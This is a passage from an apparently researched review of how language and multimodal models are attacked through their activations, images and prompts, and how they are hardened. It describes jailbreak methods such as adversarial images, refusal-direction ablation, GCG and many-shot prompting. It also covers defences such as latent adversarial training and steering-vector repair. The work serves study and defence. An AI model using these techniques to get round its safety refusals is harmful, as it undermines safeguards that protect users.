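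The activations of one token at the start of the context could therefore still control about eight tokens at the end. The number of controlled tokens fell from 24 at a distance of 100 tokens to 8 at 2,000, or roughly four fewer for each doubling of the distance. At that rate, control would run out after several thousand more tokens, but this model's context window is too short to test this, and models with much longer windows may behave differently.

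### What Fort's experiment leaves open

Fort did not limit the size of the perturbation and leaves size-limited attacks to future work. His results therefore measure how much an attacker can achieve with complete freedom over a few vectors. An image attacker who can change each pixel by at most eight brightness steps has a much harder task. The values of κ do not measure how small a change to the activations would be enough for an attack to succeed.

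The models had no safety training, so the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could overcome a refusal. Overcoming a refusal may take less control than forcing an exact sequence, because many replies would satisfy the attacker and the first few words may determine how the model continues. But training a model to refuse could also change how its activations respond to such attacks.

The targets were random tokens, which no real attacker would want. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it should need fewer bits of control per token. Fort's initial tests with natural text didn't suggest a big difference, which counts slightly against an explanation based on counting bits, but he doesn't give figures for those tests. In the standard tests, the attacked tokens also made up the whole context. Only the tests of distance included text that the attacker couldn't change.

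It is also unclear how much of the target the model produced at the 50 per cent mark. Under the definition in the text, an attack succeeds only if the model produces the whole target, but according to the captions, the curves show the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly. If the captions are right, the model got half the tokens wrong at the length that defines κ.

### Pictures as a way into the activations

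Fort's other example of direct access is a multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text. A typical design has an image encoder, a network that divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A further layer converts these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream. The model then places them among the vectors for the text tokens and processes them all with the same layers. If E is the encoder and W the conversion, a picture x enters the language model as

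h_image = W · E(x)

To make the model write a particular text, an attacker solves

maximise log P(target text | W · E(x + δ), prompt) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each step is a smooth or nearly smooth function of the pixels, so the gradient passes from the output text back through the language model and the encoder to the image. The attacker can therefore use PGD as they would against an image classifier, which isn't possible with text tokens.

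A picture also gives the attacker many more choices than a sentence. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet-sized picture can take up to 17 levels. That makes about 615,000 bits, roughly the number in 39,000 text tokens. But the attacker can't set the picture's vectors freely, as Fort could, because they have to find pixels that make the encoder produce those vectors. Fort's law therefore doesn't predict how much text a picture can control.

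Some designs round the image vectors to a fixed set of codes. *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes visual tokens this way, while the design Fort cites inserts continuous vectors. Gradients can't pass directly through the rounding step, but attackers can try replacing it with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients, a method that defeated rounding defences in image classifiers.

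Wu and colleagues cite two 2023 papers, by Carlini and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, as examples of attacks that perturb images to get past a model's safeguards. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi and colleagues optimised one image to make an open multimodal model more likely to write a small set of harmful sentences. With that image in the prompt, the model also followed many other harmful instructions that it would normally refuse. Like the universal perturbation for image classifiers, the image worked on cases that weren't used to optimise it.

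FigStep, another attack that Wu and colleagues describe, puts the harmful request into the image as readable text and pairs it with a harmless typed prompt. It relies on the model's ability to read and needs no gradients, so keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it.

An attacker who wants to perturb images for a closed model has to compute the perturbations on open models and hope they transfer. The evidence on transfer varies with the attacker's goal. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Zhaoyi Li and colleagues claim success rates above 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, all closed models that OpenAI has since superseded. It also cites *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*.

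These two results are compatible because the attacks had different aims. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues made the models describe something other than what the picture showed. To do that, an attacker has to mislead the encoder, and encoders trained on similar pictures may share weaknesses. To make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, the attacker also has to change how the language model responds, which varies more between models.

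More recent work still treats false descriptions as a separate problem. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) studies how to make a model identify one chosen thing in place of another with a budget of at most 4/255, which is RobustBench's budget for ImageNet. A false description could do harm in a shopping assistant or a program that acts on screenshots, even if the model never breaks a safety rule.

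Studies can also overstate an attack's success if they count any change in the reply. *VisInject* (2026) distinguishes disruption, in which the picture spoils or alters the answer, from injection, in which the model writes what the attacker chose. If an attacker wants a model to recommend a certain website, a garbled description of the photo is disruption but not injection. An attack may disrupt most answers but inject the chosen text into very few. The project used 21 universal images to make 147 adversarial photos and scored 6,615 pairs of replies separately for disruption and injection.

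### What remains for someone who can only type

A user of a closed, text-only model can't add a vector, remove a direction or compute a gradient. They choose tokens, and the model computes the activations from them. Fort considers this restriction a real protection because it greatly reduces the number of dimensions an attacker can use.

The protection is far from complete, because text also changes activations. Arditi and colleagues appended a computed string to harmful instructions, and it suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B without any steering. Finding such a string by gradient requires the weights, but an attacker can compute it on an open model and try it on a closed one. Automated prompt attacks such as PAIR and TAP don't need gradients.

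Fort needed to replace at least eight input tokens to control one output token. This ratio also understates how much control an attacker has through text prompts, because Fort was forcing the model to produce exact sequences of random tokens. Someone who wants a harmful answer will accept any wording that contains it.

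## Can language models be hardened against changes to their activations?

Developers can make their own steering vectors safer, and they can train a model to keep refusing harmful requests when something disturbs its activations. Both defences have worked in tests on mostly small open models. But few of the tests included an attacker who had adapted to the defence, and no training can restrict what someone with the weights does to the model.

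### Removing the refusal component from a steering vector

A developer may want to steer a model without making it easier for users to jailbreak. The test in which Li and colleagues removed each trait vector's overlap with the refusal direction r also serves as a possible repair. In symbols, the developer replaces the vector v with

v′ = v − (r · v) r

This is directional ablation applied to the steering vector instead of the model's activations, so the model keeps its own component along r.

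The repair cut the average disturbance by only roughly 15 to 25 per cent in most models. For Qwen 14B, with prompts that dictated the start of the reply, the average change in attack success fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. This average includes both increases and decreases in attack success, so weakening a vector's protective effect also counts as an improvement.

The formula often removes very little of the vector. If v has a cosine similarity of −0.1 with r, the subtraction leaves 99.5 per cent of v's length, along with any overlap with other refusal directions. Li and colleagues used only two fixed prompt attacks, so they didn't test whether an attacker could find prompts that exploit a repaired vector.

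### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used gradient descent to find a direction b to remove, instead of continuing to assume that r was the right one. They subtracted the component of v along b and used the result as the new steering vector. The search aimed to restore refusals of harmful requests, with the constraints that the vector keep its intended effect and that the model not refuse more harmless requests than it did without steering.

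To measure lost refusals, they compared the probabilities of words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", with and without steering:

D = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

The sum is over the refusal words s, where p is a word's probability under the unsteered model and q is its probability under the steered model. If steering lowers one word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, that word adds 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.36, to D. If the repaired vector instead raises the probability to 0.95, the word adds about −0.05. The search can therefore lower D further by making refusals more likely than they were before steering, so the limit on false refusals is essential.

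The full search minimises

D + λ₁(E − ε₁) + λ₂(F − ε₂)

where E measures how far the intended effect has changed, F measures added refusals of harmless requests, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits. Each λ grows while its limit is broken and shrinks while it is respected, so nobody has to choose the balance by hand.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness on three models. The table shows attack success averaged over the three vectors and seven kinds of prompt, from plain requests to automated jailbreaks.

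| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Component along r removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the component along r undid 13 to 45 per cent of the increase that steering had caused. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in the Llama model and lowered the rates in both Qwen models to below their unsteered levels.

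The repaired vectors mostly kept their intended effect. On a behaviour score from 0 to 10, their average shift was 105 per cent of the original vectors' shift for Qwen 7B, 113 per cent for Llama and 88 per cent for Qwen 14B. False refusals of ordinary instructions hardly changed. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, false refusals rose by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vectors, but stayed within 3.2 points of the unsteered rate.

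Another experiment on Llama shows how much the two limits matter. The original corrigibility vector raised attack success by 18.4 points, and the repaired one raised it by 1.6. Without either limit, the search brought attack success slightly below the unsteered rate, but false refusals rose by 50 points, which made the model nearly useless. Measured by attack success alone, this model would have looked better than the one steered with the repaired vector.

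Li and Kasneci conclude that a separable part of the steering vector causes the harm and contributes little to the intended effect. However, their method can change a vector a great deal, so it doesn't establish this by itself. For example, removing the direction (0.8, −0.6) from v = (1, 0) leaves (0.36, 0.48). Their general formula includes rescaling to the original length, which gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector 53 degrees from v. With rescaling, the method can produce any vector of the original length at less than 90 degrees to v. The results therefore show that a safer vector exists in that range. Whether it is the original vector minus a small harmful part depends on how far the search turned it.

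Removing two, four or eight perpendicular directions from the power-seeking vector was no better overall than removing one. This result is little evidence of how many directions control refusal, because subtracting several directions from a single vector is the same as subtracting one combined vector, which a single well-chosen direction can also do. The differences between the versions must come from the search.

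The repair also worked against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, three automated attacks that were not used in the search. GCG uses gradients to compute a string of characters that makes a model comply. At the strongest setting, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success against Qwen 14B by 47.7 points, while the repaired vectors raised it by 1.4. All three attacks adjust their prompts to a target model, but the paper does not make clear whether that target had the repaired vector applied. If the researchers computed the prompts against a different version of the model, they tested only transferred prompts, which are easier to resist.

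### Steering towards refusal

A developer can also steer with refusal as the goal, rather than repair a vector meant for something else. In *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) built a difference-in-means vector from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts. They added it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while the model wrote the first few tokens of its reply.

They tested it on WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 harmful prompts disguised as innocent ones and 210 harmless prompts in a similar style. Attack success fell from 51.9 to 31.3 per cent, a drop of 20.6 points. A written instruction to act responsibly lowered the rate only to 47.3 per cent. The abstract's figures of about 40 per cent fewer successful attacks and 52 per cent more refusals are relative changes.

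Refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 5.2 to 7.1 per cent, or from 11 to 15 of the 210. Some increase is likely with any fixed vector, because it shifts the model's activations in the same way on harmless and harmful prompts. Four extra refusals are too few to estimate the increase well, and the study reports no false-refusal rate for ordinary requests.

The paper defines its vector as the safe average minus the unsafe average, the reverse of the usual refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues' results suggest that adding such a vector should weaken refusals, so either the printed sign is wrong or the researchers used a negative strength.

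WildJailbreak's prompts existed before the defence, so the test doesn't measure how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Borah and colleagues found that the defence failed most often on technical requests, which can plausibly be read as harmless. An attacker who knew this could deliberately phrase requests that way. Wu and colleagues warn that steering vectors built from contrasting prompts often fail on new kinds of attack. For models that accept pictures, they instead refine the vector through reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that match the picture and contain no toxic language.

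### Latent adversarial training

A model can also learn to withstand changes to its activations. Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation used in adversarial training from the input into the network. Let f be the layers before the perturbation and g the layers after it. Training then solves

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Here x is a prompt and y is the desired reply, such as a refusal. As with images, training alternates between running a PGD attack and updating the weights.

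The method might protect against jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet. In a simplified picture, a harmful request produces the activations h and a disguised version produces h + δ. If the model refuses under every change to h of length up to ε, it also refuses the disguised version whenever δ is no longer than ε, even if the developer has never seen the wording. This protection isn't guaranteed, because PGD can miss the worst change and a good disguise may move the activations farther than ε.

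Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* to defend against unforeseen attacks and trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They state that they do not aim to defend against attackers with access to the activations.

The clearest result for latent adversarial training concerns images. A ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet and tested with 18 kinds of attack not used in training. On a measure combining ordinary accuracy with accuracy under attack, latent adversarial training improved the network 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a classifier of violent text, the advantage was only 1.1 per cent. In some configurations, both kinds of training made a language model more susceptible to the trojan planted in it.

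Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner attacker a definite goal. Each training prompt came with a refusal y and a harmful reply ỹ. The attacker solved

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

to make the harmful reply likely, and the weight update then made the refusal likely under the same δ. In practice, the researchers perturbed four layers at once, only at the prompt's tokens.

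The Llama-3 8B comparison covered the original model, a version with extra refusal training, and a version that combined refusal training with adversarial training on both the token embeddings and the deeper activations.

| | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the first words of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
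| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example dialogues, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The first six rows give attack success rates. The adversarially trained model did at least as well as the others on each, but lost 2.5 points on general knowledge. These results don't show that the latent part produced the whole gain, because no version of Llama-3 was adversarially trained on the embeddings alone. The absolute rates may also be too high, because the researchers read replies and estimated that in some cases most of the successes their automatic judge counted were false alarms.

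GCG and AutoPrompt use a model's gradients to guide their search, and PAIR revises its prompts after reading the replies, so all three can adjust to a hardened model. But none of them exploits a weakness specific to latent adversarial training, whereas the attacks that broke many image defences exploited weaknesses specific to those defences. The researchers still found prompts that worked when they searched by hand, including one that presented a harmful question as schoolwork. All six attacks in the table used text, so they did not directly test the model against altered activations, which it had been trained to resist.

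### Training with random noise

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tested a hardened model by changing its activations. Before the model generates each new token, their basic attack adds a random vector to the activation at one layer, scaled to have the same mean and standard deviation as that activation. The vector is therefore as long as the activation, since vectors with the same number of entries, mean and standard deviation have the same length, although the paper describes such shifts as small.

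At the most vulnerable layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this noise made 41 per cent of 100 harmful requests succeed. For 96 per cent of the requests, it worked in at least one layer. A version that follows the gradient, as FGSM does for images, raised the success rate at the most vulnerable layer to 82 per cent.

For the defence, they collected cases in which noise had broken a refusal, added fresh noise at the same layers, and trained the model to give its original safe reply anyway. They then averaged the old and new weights:

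θ = λ · θ_hardened + (1 − λ) · θ_original

A larger λ keeps more of the defence. The chosen λ was the largest value up to 0.5 that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within 5 points of the original. Attack success in the table is averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | λ | Attack success | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
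|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.5 | 57% → 22% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.5 | 29% → 9% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 28% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

The smallest improvement came with the smallest λ. Llama 3.1 could keep only a tenth of the change in its weights before it lost too much accuracy, so the defence's effect on accuracy varies a good deal between models. Three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, improved by 14 to 21 points. In a separate check, the automatic judge agreed with human labels in only 79 per cent of cases, so small differences are weak evidence.

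Gu and colleagues used the same kind of random noise for training and testing. They don't report how the hardened models performed against their own gradient attack, which had doubled the success rate at the most vulnerable layer of the original Llama 3.1. Training on random noise may not protect against such an attack, since it barely protected a digit classifier from FGSM. Noise as large as the activation is a harsher form of training, so it may help more, but showing that would require testing the hardened models against the gradient attack.

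### An attacker who recomputes the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing an attacker who knows the defence. They compared three versions of Llama-2 7B: the standard chat model, one with adversarial training on its token embeddings, and one with latent adversarial training at the fourth layer. They then computed a new refusal direction for each version and removed it from the activations. An attacker with access to the weights would do the same, since training can move the direction.

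| Version of Llama-2 7B | Harmful requests still refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 20.4% | 16.9–23.9% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 38.1% | 33.9–42.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 13.7–20.1% |

Latent training gave no protection against this attack. Abbas and colleagues describe the result as notably worse than standard training, but the gap of 3.5 points is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The benefit of training on the embeddings is much clearer, but even that model answered most of the harmful requests.

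When the researchers attacked the latent-trained model with the standard model's refusal direction instead, it resisted the attack better than the standard model did. Testing only with that direction would therefore have made the defence look successful.

Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over many. They split the differences in activations between harmful and harmless prompts into perpendicular components. The two largest accounted for about 74 per cent of the variance after latent training, compared with 54 per cent in the standard model, so a single vector can capture refusal more accurately. The latent-trained model's direction was the most effective against all three versions.

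This experiment tested the untargeted method of Casper and colleagues on one old model against one attack. The targeted version of Sheshadri and colleagues might not fail in the same way.

A more direct response is to use ablation during training. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes a method that removes the refusal direction from the activations for harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. Because the direction changes as the weights change, the training program recomputes it at regular intervals from fresh samples of harmful and harmless prompts. The method doesn't search for the worst perturbation, so it should need less computation than PGD. But the model is trained against one direction at a time, and several directions can control refusal, so an attacker can look for others.

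Researchers are still working to reduce the computation that latent training requires. Sheshadri and colleagues needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than an earlier defence that computed adversarial text during training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a lighter form of latent training that avoids updating all the weights.

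### What someone with the weights can still do

All these defences can help against a user who can only send the model text. Someone who runs the model can leave out a protective steering vector or add a harmful one. Detectors that check a model's activations for signs of an attack don't solve this problem, because attackers can fool them too.

The protection from latent adversarial training is stored in the model's weights, but it covers only activation changes up to the chosen ε, and whoever runs the model can make larger ones. They can also fine-tune the model to undo the training, or download an unhardened version if the developer has released one. The Llama and Qwen models in these experiments were all public before the researchers hardened them.

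No training can make a model refuse under every possible change to its activations. A single matrix converts the final activation into token scores, so someone who can set that activation freely can give practically any token the highest score, whatever the earlier layers have learned. Fort's experiments showed that even changes at the start of the network can force a model to produce long stretches of text.

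However, an attacker who dictates every token must already know the text. A model is more dangerous when it supplies harmful knowledge the attacker lacks, which it can do only if that knowledge is still in its weights. Training a model to refuse does not remove the knowledge. Unlearning methods try to, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well the removal lasts in Zephyr 7B, an open model, using questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Briefly retraining the model on two examples recovered an average of 74.7 per cent of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. When they combined unlearning with latent adversarial training, the same two examples still recovered 59.9 per cent.

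## Do larger models and more data remove these weaknesses?

Image classifiers are harder to fool when they are larger and trained on more data, but the best ones still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Each further gain requires much more computation. Size alone doesn't reliably protect language models against prompt attacks, although larger models learn more from each example of an attack. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether larger language models are easier or harder to steer.

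### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as the model, the data or the computation grows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images varied in quality because they came from several generators with different settings.

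If the synthetic pictures were as good as real ones, one version of the law would be

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters on the right are constants fitted to the results. The loss L combines errors on unaltered and attacked pictures. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but nothing shrinks E. Two versions of the law put E at 0.48 and 0.52. With 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, they predict a loss of 0.53 and 0.56, which is already close to the floor. Imperfect synthetic pictures raise the floor itself, to about 0.56 for one of the best generators.

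The law also shows how to divide computation between network size and the number of training pictures. With ten times the computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large (10^0.48) and see about 3.3 times as many pictures (10^0.52). The previous leading method used a network too large for its computing budget. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more pictures and raised robust accuracy from 70.69 to 71.59 per cent. With more computation, they reached 73.71 per cent, which they round to 74.

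They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, no matter how much computation is used. They also estimate that people would classify about 90 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly, and that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match them. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time roughly 3,000 years. Their own best model took more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of up to a billion, and small errors in the fitted exponents could change the answer enormously. The conclusion that scaling alone is impractical is safer, because it would hold even if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

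### Attacked pictures that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the 90 per cent limit for a classifier with unlimited data to the attack, which can change what a picture shows. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and moving every colour value by eight brightness steps, which the budget allows, can make a blurry horse look like some other animal. An answer still counts towards robust accuracy only if it matches the picture's original label.

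To find out how often this happens, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled the best network. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. For 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, so the attack had created a fairly convincing picture of something else.

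The three people would average 90.46 per cent accuracy over the whole test set of 10,000 pictures if they got the other 7,371 right. This is very close to the predicted limit for networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues take it as support for their scaling law.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The invalid pictures are only 7.3 per cent of the test set, so they alone would put the limit nearer 93 per cent. The other human errors were on pictures the study counts as valid, and the raters also misjudged some of the unaltered originals. Three people from one research team are also a very small sample. AutoAttack generated the changes to fool the network, so the study doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them.

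Invalid pictures also do not explain why networks do worse than people, because the gap is 17 percentage points with or without them. Removing them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent and the human average to 96.46 per cent.

Invalid pictures may become more common as classifiers improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks computed against robust networks fool people more easily. If so, testing a strong classifier with an attack budget of 8/255 leaves fewer valid pictures than testing a weak one, and the highest achievable score could fall as classifiers get better.

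### Progress since 2024

RobustBench shows no further gain from scale. According to Bunzel, its newest model dates from 2024. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added an operator to a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had already trained, but a stronger attack erased the apparent gain. The method didn't rely on scale. Amini and colleagues left the weights unchanged, ran the training images through the network once to measure the mean and spread of its activations, and searched for the best width of the range to flatten. This takes almost no compute compared with training a larger network.

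The leaderboard provides little evidence on whether extra data helps with larger images. Of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track, 26.5 per cent used additional training data, but only one of the 30 ImageNet models did. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their laws still need testing on other datasets and kinds of network. The number of classes also matters. With the same budget of 8/255, the average robust accuracy in Bunzel's survey is 53.44 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 32.12 per cent for CIFAR-100.

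### Ordinary classifiers and visible changes

Most image models in use have never had adversarial training, but they have grown much larger. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 of them, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. It used six kinds of change that need no access to the model: random shifts in colour or brightness, two sets of geometric patterns laid over the picture, manipulated objects, ordinary corruptions such as noise, and artistic renderings. None of these had a size limit. The attack success rate was the share of pictures that the model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

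On average, ten times as much training data lowered the success rate by 3.2 per cent, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4 per cent. Both figures are percentage points, as the fitted formula for data shows:

attack success (in per cent) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures)

According to the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of pictures lowers the success rate by 3.16 percentage points. The predicted rate falls from about 36 per cent with the smallest dataset to about 23 per cent with the largest. Matching the effect of a tenfold increase in model size would take roughly 18,000 times as much data.

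Even this may overstate the effect of data, because the models trained on more pictures also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data lowered attack success by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size still lowered it by 12.53 points.

But these 36 models differ in much more than size and data, so the fit can't isolate the effect of either. Among versions of CLIP (a model trained on pictures and their captions) with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. The quality of the data also seems to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3 per cent. Two models trained on about 155 times as many pictures were almost as robust, and Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's success to its carefully selected training data.

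Training on a particular kind of change can make up for small size. ResNet50, with 25.6 million weights, was one of the most vulnerable models until the researchers retrained it on pictures with geometric patterns. It then came close to human accuracy on such pictures, and the improvement extended to new shapes and rotations but not to new colours. Six people who took the same test stayed above 93 per cent accuracy even with the heaviest pattern, where the best models missed about 13 per cent of the pictures that people recognised.

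These results can't be compared with the figures on RobustBench, because the patterns laid over the pictures, though easy to see, aren't designed to exploit the weaknesses of a particular network. An ordinarily trained network can do fairly well against such patterns and still get every picture wrong under AutoAttack, as WideResNet-28-10 does on CIFAR-10. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work, so their trends don't show that larger ordinary classifiers resist those attacks any better.

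### Prompt attacks on larger language models

Language models also come in families of different sizes, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned most of these models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes a correct answer, so these tests didn't need a judge to interpret the replies.

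The attacker added a short string of tokens to the end of the text. The main attack, GCG, computed a separate string for each text, which makes it stronger than an attack that has to find a single string for many texts.

Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, however, the attack worked better on a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one about 50 times smaller. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen models, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam.

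In a test closer to an ordinary jailbreak, Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, counting only requests that a model had refused before the attack. Each model was more robust than the next smaller one. The researchers think safety training explains why these results differ from those for the classifiers, which had none. Qwen's developer hasn't published all the details of its training, so it's unclear from this test how much of the benefit came from size and how much from differences in safety training.

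Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut attack success from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and the smaller models reached the same level with less computation in total. Large models that started out more robust remained so, but their advantage didn't grow.

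A defence also has to work against attacks that the developer didn't train on. Regardless of size, models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string without gradients. When the attacker moved the string slightly, from the end of the text to a point 90 per cent of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones gained less from the training. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning.

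### The attacker's computation against the defender's

Attackers can also buy more computation. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack, for trained and untrained models alike. They then asked how much an attacker must spend to succeed 2 per cent of the time against a Pythia spam filter, after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the results lie roughly on straight lines, so

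attacker's computation ≈ k · (defender's computation)^s

The exponent s is the slope of the line, and it was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. If both sides doubled their compute, attack success would rise.

Attacking a larger model takes more computation for the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more computation than defence if this trend continues. Some of the increase arises because every attack they tested runs the target model many times, and larger models take more computation to run. An attacker who finds a working string on a small model and tries it on a large one would avoid much of that computation, but the comparison doesn't include this kind of attack.

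The comparison also covers only one kind of defence. Latent adversarial training needs less computation than GCG to find useful examples, and Howe and colleagues note that this might shift the balance towards the defender.

### Longer prompts and longer reasoning

Some abilities that come with scale create new weaknesses. Howe and colleagues cite Anil and colleagues (2024), who jailbroke the most capable models of their time by filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The attack worked better as the prompt grew longer, so a model that accepts more text can be attacked more effectively this way. Howe and colleagues say the cause may be the number of bad examples or a general weakness of models built for long prompts.

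Spending more computation on each answer, which for a reasoning model means a longer chain of thought, may improve robustness. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zaremba and colleagues as evidence that it can do so reliably. It should help most against attackers who can only send text. An attacker who can steer the model may be able to change the reasoning too, as Yang and colleagues did with a small DeepSeek model.

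### Steering and model size

Li and colleagues' study of trait vectors has the most direct comparison of steering across model sizes, because it includes four versions of Qwen2.5. Their results only partly support their conclusion that the effects of steering on safety grow with scale.

For attacks in which the prompt dictated the start of the reply, the table's second column shows how strongly a trait vector's effect on attack success depended on the vector's overlap with the refusal direction. The other columns give the average change in attack success, up or down, in percentage points, across all nine traits and all steering strengths.

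| Qwen2.5 model | Slope of the fitted line | Average change, no prompt attack | Average change, reply's opening dictated | Average change, refusal language banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7B | −125 | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| 14B | −181 | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| 32B | −193 | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Larger models are not always more disturbed by steering. From 7B to 32B, attack success does depend steadily more on the steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Compared with a perpendicular vector, a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 is predicted to raise attack success by an extra 12.5 points in the 7B model and 19.3 points in the 32B model. But as model size increases, the average change in attack success under the same prompt attack rises from 13.5 to 20.6 points and then falls to 12.7. The average change rises throughout when refusal language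 is banned, and is smallest in the largest model when there is no prompt attack.

The slope and the average change can move in opposite directions because a vector's effect depends on two things:

effect ≈ slope × overlap

If this relation held exactly, dividing the average change by the size of the slope would give a typical overlap of about 0.11 at 7B and 14B, and 0.07 at 32B. This would mean that a given overlap affects the 32B model more than the smaller models, but that its trait vectors overlap less with the refusal direction. The calculation is rough because the fitted line doesn't capture the whole effect of a vector.

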